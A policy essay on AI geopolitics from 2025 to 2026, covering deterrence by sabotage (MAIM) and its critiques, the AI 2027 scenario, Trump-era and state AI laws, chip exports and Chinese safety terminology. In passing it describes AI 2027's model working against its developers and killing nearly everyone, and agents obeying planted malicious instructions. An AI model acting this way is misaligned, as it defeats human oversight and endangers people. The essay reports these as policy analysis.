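Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, which had called for a two-generation American lead in chips. Wang ran Scale AI, a defence contractor, and in January had told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI war". Even so, all three rejected an open rush to build superintelligence. They thought rivals would find such an effort intolerable and sabotage it. They recommended using the threat of sabotage to deter everyone from trying, while the United States kept dangerous AI away from terrorists and stayed competitive in chips and ordinary uses of AI.

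*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, an American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and staff find evidence that a later model is working against them. The story has two endings. In one, the Americans press on because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and switch to systems they can supervise, but a very small group of people ends up with enormous power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted a race without endorsing one.

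The best evidence that a senior official read any of these texts is that Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government might ever pause AI development, and Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He gave this reason even though he had read a story in which fear of China leads to catastrophe.

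The evidence that the other texts influenced policy is weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that Aschenbrenner's work has "reportedly been influential in US policy circles". Ivanka Trump recommended it online in September 2024, but she held no office. The commission reported directly to Congress, which did not fund the programme it proposed. In November 2025 President Trump compared a new federal effort, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, but it aimed to use AI in scientific research. *Superintelligence Strategy* drew detailed replies from defence analysts, including some at the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the American government.

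Officials had other reasons to expect powerful AI soon. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI and dealt with the leading companies for years, said in March 2025 that he thought extremely capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's term. These texts probably did more to give officials a vocabulary and some scenarios than to convince them that powerful AI was coming soon.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

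Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under this scheme, a state that sees a rival nearing an AI monopoly disrupts the rival's project, perhaps by corrupting a training run and, if that fails, by attacking data centres. Every state expects this response, so none tries for a monopoly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed means similar to MAIM's in 2023, when he wrote in *Time* that countries should agree to halt frontier AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes. In his proposal the threat of airstrikes would enforce a treaty, while MAIM could start without one.

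Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the state that interferes:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence.
2. In that case, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months.
3. In that case, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

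He puts these premises at about 70%, 60% and 60%, which gives about 25% for all three. He can multiply them because his second and third estimates assume that the earlier premises hold. But the result is very sensitive to the estimates. It would be 51% if each premise were at 80%, and 12.5% at 50%.

**Would China expect to be dominated?** In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance. They estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States and think it could steal a finished American model. They also think nuclear weapons would probably still deter attacks. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent attacker. An attacker would have to disable almost every warhead at once to be safe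 from retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a few months' lead could become a huge gap in ability once AI systems do all AI research without people, a process they call an intelligence recursion. This argument depends on very fast progress, which is also a problem for MAIM. Delaney notes that China might not notice a very fast take-off in time, while a slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead. MAIM therefore needs a take-off that lasts months or a few years. He also thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of model can become superintelligent, so they may not see the danger coming.

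Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would struggle to follow each other's progress as closely as deterrence requires. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that it would be hard to spot the threshold before a rival crosses it. MIRI explains that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software flaws, and that they can improve a model a great deal after its main training, so a foreign spy agency would find it hard to judge a rival's progress from a distance.

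Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at most laboratories is so lax that well-resourced states can get information from them, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' AI. They also think states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, since a state is supposed to make the threat in response to a breach, which it can detect only if it already has inspections. A state might avoid this problem by basing its first demands on spying and satellite images, but these would show a project's size more reliably than its AI's capabilities.

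According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM also requires projects to be secure enough that terrorists cannot steal a model, yet open enough for a rival state to watch and disrupt them. The same weakness in a laboratory could easily let in both. The race model raises another concern about openness, because in that model teams take more risks when they know more about their rivals. A credible threat of sabotage might reverse that effect by making haste pointless. Without one, transparency could just let each side see how close the race is.

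Hendrycks's main example of a red line that would trigger an attack is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI says this is about as late as anyone could react. It also expects "salami slicing", in which a developer automates research so gradually that no single step justifies an attack. Later events favour MIRI's view. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of a feedback loop, with AI speeding up AI research, were arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering coding agents were doing, but nobody could have identified the day it began.

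Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about ambiguity in general, but an automated research programme is harder to recognise than a blackout, because from outside it looks much like an ordinary programme. A vague threat against it therefore leaves more room for a mistaken attack or no attack at all.

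MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly delay a superintelligence project, because developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other, and MIRI's analyst never saw this halt development. A delay may not deter a government that thinks world dominance is at stake. Deterring such a government would take a threat to hit other targets as well, which is far more dangerous.

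Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it does not stop a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These benefits are plausible, but they support a much weaker claim than the original one that no state would dare to try.

The most serious objections concern escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in a 2018 nuclear policy document that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. For now, most people see training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a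 rival's seemingly harmless research. They add that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, and that most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where the two countries might fight anyway.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote the phrase, consider the bid for dominance to be the aggression and sabotage to be self-defence. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring, and that agreed escalation steps would at least make those dangers more orderly.

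Hendrycks and Khoja have a point about the comparison, since an unregulated race is hardly safe. But they also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' work or stealing it. Their case that states would want to interfere with each other's projects is stronger than their case that this interference would settle into a balance. In April 2025, MIRI asked why there were still no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. One likely reason is that few governments then believed the first premise.

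Several critics offered alternatives. MIRI wanted earlier red lines at points that outsiders can monitor, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, although states would then give up some benefits of AI sooner. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from RAND, proposed mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, suggested making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive a crisis. But a data centre that can survive an attack is also harder to stop, so resilience would weaken deterrence under MAIM.

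### The limits of the nuclear analogy

MAIM is named after nuclear deterrence, and the commission's programme was named after the first nuclear weapons project. Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, can be detected in time to respond, and is usually easy to trace. The victim can still strike back, and the counterattack will almost certainly succeed. Warheads do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney found four of these features missing for AI and the other three doubtful.

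Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A state acts before its rival succeeds, as with attempts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, so it need not survive a first strike or even reveal who it is. This answers some of the seven comparisons, but it removes much of the reassurance that the analogy with MAD provides. Under MAD, leaders only have to refrain from attacking, which nuclear powers have managed for decades, whereas MAIM requires a leader to attack first, on uncertain evidence, whenever a rival ignores the threat.

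AI also differs from nuclear weapons in more basic ways. It is a general technology that companies sell for thousands of civilian purposes, and private firms lead its development, whereas states built the bomb. Inspectors can count warheads far more easily than they can measure what a piece of software can do. For these reasons, many of the researchers in Hatz's review of 43 works avoid calling the whole competition an arms race.

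Hatz still defends the comparison, because most of its uses do not require the two to be alike. It gives people words for strategic problems, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows which policies have failed before. The best example of such a failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put nuclear technology under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, once each superpower could destroy the other.

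According to a 2025 study that Hatz reviews, a rival will not think a deal fair if it locks in one country's lead. This is a problem for anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, wants the United States to get far ahead and then offer China terms. China would have as much reason to suspect the offer as the Soviet Union had in 1946. The same history gives some support to MAIM, since shared vulnerability eventually produced restraint. But that took years and at least one crisis, in Cuba, that nearly ended in nuclear war.

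Stafford and colleagues (2022), also covered in the review, combined a model of arms races with a model of patent races. They found that spending on safety can sometimes increase danger because it encourages a state to deploy an immature system sooner. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they found that races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

### *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and the call for a ban

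In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether removing safety rules would help them win. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and says this belief assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that going faster without them makes a country safer overall.

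Abiri argues that a lead would not last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems falling from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gave up safety rules for such a lead would bear the loss long after the lead was gone. But the figures cover models that anyone could test, and are weak evidence of what each country could do with its total computing power, where the United States was well ahead. They also cannot rule out the sudden jump that Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks expected from automated research. Abiri's argument is weakest if that jump comes, because a lead of a few months could then matter enormously.

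Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He acknowledges that much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness and could lead companies to invent cleaner technology. An AI company that has to delay a release for safety tests may gain less than a carmaker that had to cut emissions and could then sell the cleaner car, though customers do pay for reliability.

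His argument about security covers three periods. In the near term, a lack of rules makes cyber attacks and mass disinformation easier. In the medium term, capable models could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, states would race to deploy systems none of them could control. The second danger is the hardest for supporters of deregulation to answer, because a pathogen designed with an American model can infect Americans even if the United States beats China.

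Abiri thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Some supporters certainly had such motives, but his explanation does not fit everyone in this debate. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over the most important work, which few companies would welcome, and Schmidt and Wang asked for limits on the race their own industry was running. People who sincerely fear Chinese dominance can also be wrong about what deregulation would do.

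On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much broader demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, also signed this one. So did people from outside computer science, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

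In the Copenhagen School's terms, this was a more complete securitising move than the 2023 statement because it named an exceptional measure as well as a threat. It also had some public support. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, and only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. However, the institute chose the questions, and people may hold such views without basing their votes on them.

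A ban would change the race model more than any of the strategic proposals, since it would remove the prize. But it raises the same difficulty as the 2023 pause letter. The statement was a single sentence and did not explain how one country would check that another was obeying, or what would happen to a country that refused. Scientists might also struggle to agree that a system was controllable before anyone had built one, in which case the ban could be permanent, an outcome some signatories would have been content with.

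Enforcement would depend on monitoring chips and data centres, where MIRI wanted to draw its red lines. A government would need to know where the large clusters were and what ran on them whether it wanted a ban or mutual deterrence. Neither the American nor the Chinese government adopted the ban in 2025.

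## The turn from safety to competition, January 2025 to February 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Over the next year his administration made dominance the stated aim of American AI policy, refused to sign an international statement on AI and tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. But federal officials still tested models for some of the most serious dangers, and California and New York passed laws on frontier models.

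### Trump's first orders and DeepSeek's R1

The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the revocation. On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set out a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered this policy. They also had 180 days to write an action plan. The new order mentions safety only when it cites the title of Biden's order. Its only requirement for AI systems themselves is that they be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

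On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek said that training the underlying model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many chips as expected.

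Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said it proved Trump right to drop Biden's safety rules. Sacks argued that the rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*. Biden's order is also unlikely to have held American companies back, since its reporting requirement probably covered no model on the market when he signed it.

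Trump had promised the revocation months earlier, so DeepSeek's release of R1 does not explain it, but the release made the new course much easier to defend. Before R1, an official could argue that the United States had a comfortable lead and could accept some delay for testing. Few people in Washington called the lead comfortable afterwards. In Kingdon's terms, an election had changed the politics stream, and the new officials then had a problem that suited them in DeepSeek's progress.

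### The Paris summit

France held the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. It drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, ten times as many people as at Bletchley, and President Emmanuel Macron announced more than €109 billion of investment there. *France's AI Action Summit*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a deliberate move away from risk and towards adoption. Before any American spoke, the hosts had already moved most discussion of loss of control to side events, where Yoshua Bengio presented the first full international safety report.

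Vice President JD Vance went further. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he told the leaders, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He allowed that not all safety concerns should "go out the window" and promised to stop adversaries from getting AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", but he did not mention the risk of AI systems escaping control.

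Vance also argued that safety rules protect big companies. When "a massive incumbent" asks for regulation, he said, governments should ask whom it would benefit. Critics of the industry had reasonably asked the same question in 2023. But there was recent evidence against his argument in California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, the strictest American bill on frontier models, in 2024. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a break with summits where campaigners had tried to slow or pause AI development.

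About 60 governments and regional blocs, including China, signed the Paris AI summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not. The Law Gazette noted that Washington declined to give its reasons. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the security think tank RUSI, treats the explanation about diversity as widespread speculation.

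A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it difficult to pinpoint what ministers disagreed with. The stated reason fits Britain's decision three days later to give its safety institute a more explicit security role. But Britain had written and signed a rather vague declaration of its own at Bletchley, so it probably also wanted to stay close to the new US administration.

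Neither refusal is good evidence of attitudes to AI safety, because the statement barely covered the subject. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted much stricter rules than either government, had urged countries not to sign such a vague text. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

### New names for the British and American institutes

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

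Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and this was mostly true. Bias had been outside the scope of the Bletchley summit and was never the institute's main subject. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them. He told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. In July the institute launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research, which suggests that ministers still took loss of control seriously.

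In a statement dated 3 June (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025), Lutnick announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies. Under the statement, it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

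Two of CAISI's tasks had a new emphasis: assessing rival countries' AI, including hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence, and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model, and to a government that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

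Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie has the better case on misuse. In the same month as the DeepSeek report, OpenAI and Anthropic described security flaws that CAISI and its British counterpart had found in their systems. On loss of control, the evidence fits Carvao's reading better. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden had asked the American testers to check whether a model might act maliciously on its own, while Lutnick's list includes covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

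### What the AI Action Plan kept and dropped

On 23 July, the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its cover bears the title "Winning the Race", and its introduction compares AI to the space race. The plan has over 100 policy directives, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Most concern adoption, data centres, electricity, exports and skills. Trump signed three accompanying orders, which told agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, sped up approval of data centres and set up a programme to export American AI.

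Readers who knew only the Paris speech might have expected safety to vanish. The plan in fact kept a good deal of it:

| Subject | Kept or added | Dropped or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Tests by CAISI, with developers, for cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive risks | Compulsory reports under Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked |
| Research | A programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA | None |
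| Biology | Screening of DNA orders and customers, as a condition of federal research money | The lower reporting threshold for biological models, also in Biden's order |
| General risk guidance | NIST's risk management framework | The framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| Incidents | A centre for sharing AI security threats, and plans for responding to AI failures | None |
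| State laws | "Prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation | Federal AI money for states with "burdensome" rules |
| International bodies | Work with allies on chip controls and DNA screening | "Vague" codes of conduct and heavy regulation |

In its passage on interpretability (working out from a model's internals why it behaves as it does), the White House admits that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and says this makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposes research that would let the armed forces use AI systems "to their fullest potential". The National Security Commission on AI made the same argument in 2021. A safety researcher would still welcome the funding, since the same methods could reveal that a model was hiding its aims.

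The AI Action Plan also uses rivalry to justify testing frontier models. It says that because the United States leads, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. Testing American models therefore also provides intelligence about future foreign AI. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, from the Institute for Law & AI, put the section on testing first among the recommendations he was excited about, but warned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

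The biosecurity measure is the firmest of the safety proposals. Laboratories that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Screening would make a biological weapon harder to build, even for someone who had learned how from an AI model. The requirement would not cover privately funded buyers.

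The plan does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. It encourages open-weight models, lets developers decide whether to release them, and does not call for any testing before release. This is hard to reconcile with its own warning about biological weapons, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Supporters can reply that Chinese companies were releasing strong open models anyway, so American restraint would have removed only part of the supply.

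### Selling chips to China and the Gulf

In his last week in office, Biden issued the "diffusion rule", which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, largely to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. It also put the first American export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration preferred deals with individual governments, and on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and said the sales would promote "American AI dominance".

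American policy on selling AI chips to China changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to be just weak enough to sell in China under the 2023 rules. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July officials promised Nvidia the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Chinese government then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. On 8 December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. A January 2026 rule set conditions for these sales, including testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

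DeepSeek had started much of the argument over these decisions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek*, some people thought the company's success showed that export controls were useless or even counterproductive, while others doubted that it had used as little computing power as it claimed. Three days after the fall in Nvidia's shares, the leaders of the House committee on China asked the national security adviser to consider more controls on the chips DeepSeek used, a request quoted in the Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025). Companies also called for stronger controls, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

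R1 is poor evidence that controls fail. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on Nvidia's H800, which Chinese companies could buy legally until the Commerce Department tightened its first rule in October 2023. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that the company had also admitted that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck. Sam Bresnick of CSET estimated that controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, but expected the gap to widen over the next year or two as American companies installed newer chips. If he was right, the H200 decision relaxed the controls just as they were starting to work.

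Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny a protected market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. That might work if China accepted the dependence, but its reluctance to buy the H20 suggests that it wanted to use American chips only until it could replace them. The revenue deals also undercut the official reasoning of 2022, because a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to a rival building weapons. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the administration had partly desecuritised chips by making them negotiable again.

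### The fight over state laws

With no federal law on frontier models, states were the only American governments likely to write binding rules. California nearly did so in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

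Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended openness, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and California's legislature based its next bill on those ideas.

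Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI rules. Abiri notes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI race to China without it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and musicians, negotiated a five-year version, then abandoned it and moved to delete the whole provision, which the Senate did on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

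The moratorium was defeated mostly for reasons other than AI safety. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties had defended their states' right to legislate, and senators spoke mainly about children, artists and fraud. Once Blackburn's compromise collapsed, the moratorium had no chance of passing, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin of the vote shows that fear of China was not enough to pass a measure that voters could see as a favour to technology companies.

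Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The two bills have the same computing threshold, so his objection to rules based on size had evidently weakened. But SB 53 requires less of developers than SB 1047 would have. A large company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not have to hold back a dangerous model, although it can be fined for breaking its own published framework.

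New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's law. The changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
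|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main financial threshold | $100 million in training costs | $500 million in annual revenue | $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
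| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing. California's maximum fine for one violation is now equal to 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Fines this small will not deter a leading developer, but a company that publishes a false account of its precautions also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

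Trump tried again to limit state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and presented state rules as another obstacle to American leadership. The order told the attorney general to create a task force that would sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on that list could lose some broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

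A president cannot cancel a state law alone, so the order was little more than a threat until Congress or a court acted. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in 2028. The audit requirement revived one of the main duties that Newsom rejected in 2024.

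### Would safety rules have cost the lead over China?

The administration's case rests on the belief, stated in the Action Plan, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. On this view, any rule that delays American companies gives Beijing influence, and fifty different sets of state rules would delay them a great deal. Companies encouraged this belief. In a March 2025 submission that Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

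Some of this complaint is sound. If American developers had to wait months for a licence and Chinese ones did not, the delay could matter, especially if AI soon began to speed up its own development. State legislators also introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a start-up could not easily follow them all. The complaint is strongest against broad laws such as Colorado's, which covers AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing and applies to many small businesses.

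The argument is much weaker against the rules on frontier models. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Both exempt small developers from most duties, and New York copied California closely enough that one safety framework should nearly satisfy both. Most of the largest companies were already writing such frameworks for the European Union or to keep promises they made in Seoul. Complying with the state laws would have taken a few more staff to write reports, which would not have slowed the companies enough for China to catch up.

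The administration's own chip policy is a harder problem for its argument. Computing power was the clearest American advantage, and DeepSeek had named chips as its main constraint. A government that thought a few months' lead mattered more than safety rules had good reason not to export the H200. Officials could answer that they wanted the world to run on American technology, but that is an argument about market share. It doesn't show that a safety report would harm the American lead more than exporting chips would.

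### The New Delhi summit

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its organisers chose the themes of people, planet and progress, and divided the preparatory work among seven groups. One group dealt with "safe and trusted" AI, and the other six covered skills, inclusion, science, efficiency, economic development and access to computing power and data. The main worry for most countries there was that a few American and Chinese companies would own a technology that these countries could not afford to build.

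This agenda was legitimate, and Bletchley had largely ignored it. It also left little room for the newest evidence on loss of control, even though Bengio's group had published its second report two weeks earlier. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the voluntary closing declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. But Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation and had helped write the Action Plan, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI".

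In New Delhi, leading AI companies also agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. In Seoul, they had agreed not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks within limits.

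## How AI safety entered Chinese policy, 2017–2026

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes most of China's technical guidance on AI, has *anquan* in its full Chinese name, where it refers to cybersecurity. The word also appears in the title of the committee's main AI document, where the official translation is "safety". An official who promises *anquan* AI may mean a chatbot that never criticises the Communist Party, a power grid that hackers cannot reach, or a system that people can always switch off.

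The same Chinese word can be translated as "safety" or "security", so readers who always see "safety" may think that Beijing shares Bostrom's worries, and those who always see "security" may miss the passages where it does. In July 2026, people close to China's regulators still used the word mainly to refer to information control, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026).

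The word "controllable" (*kekong*) is equally ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum* that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Party bodies. The word *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is more useful to look for because it is harder to read as a reference to censorship.

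### From content rules to loss of control

The main official documents differ in what they are about and in how much force they have.

| Document | Main concern | Force |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | Jobs, ethics and security in general | Goals for ministries |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Ethics, including loss of control | Guidance |
| Generative AI rules, July 2023 | Content control | Binding |
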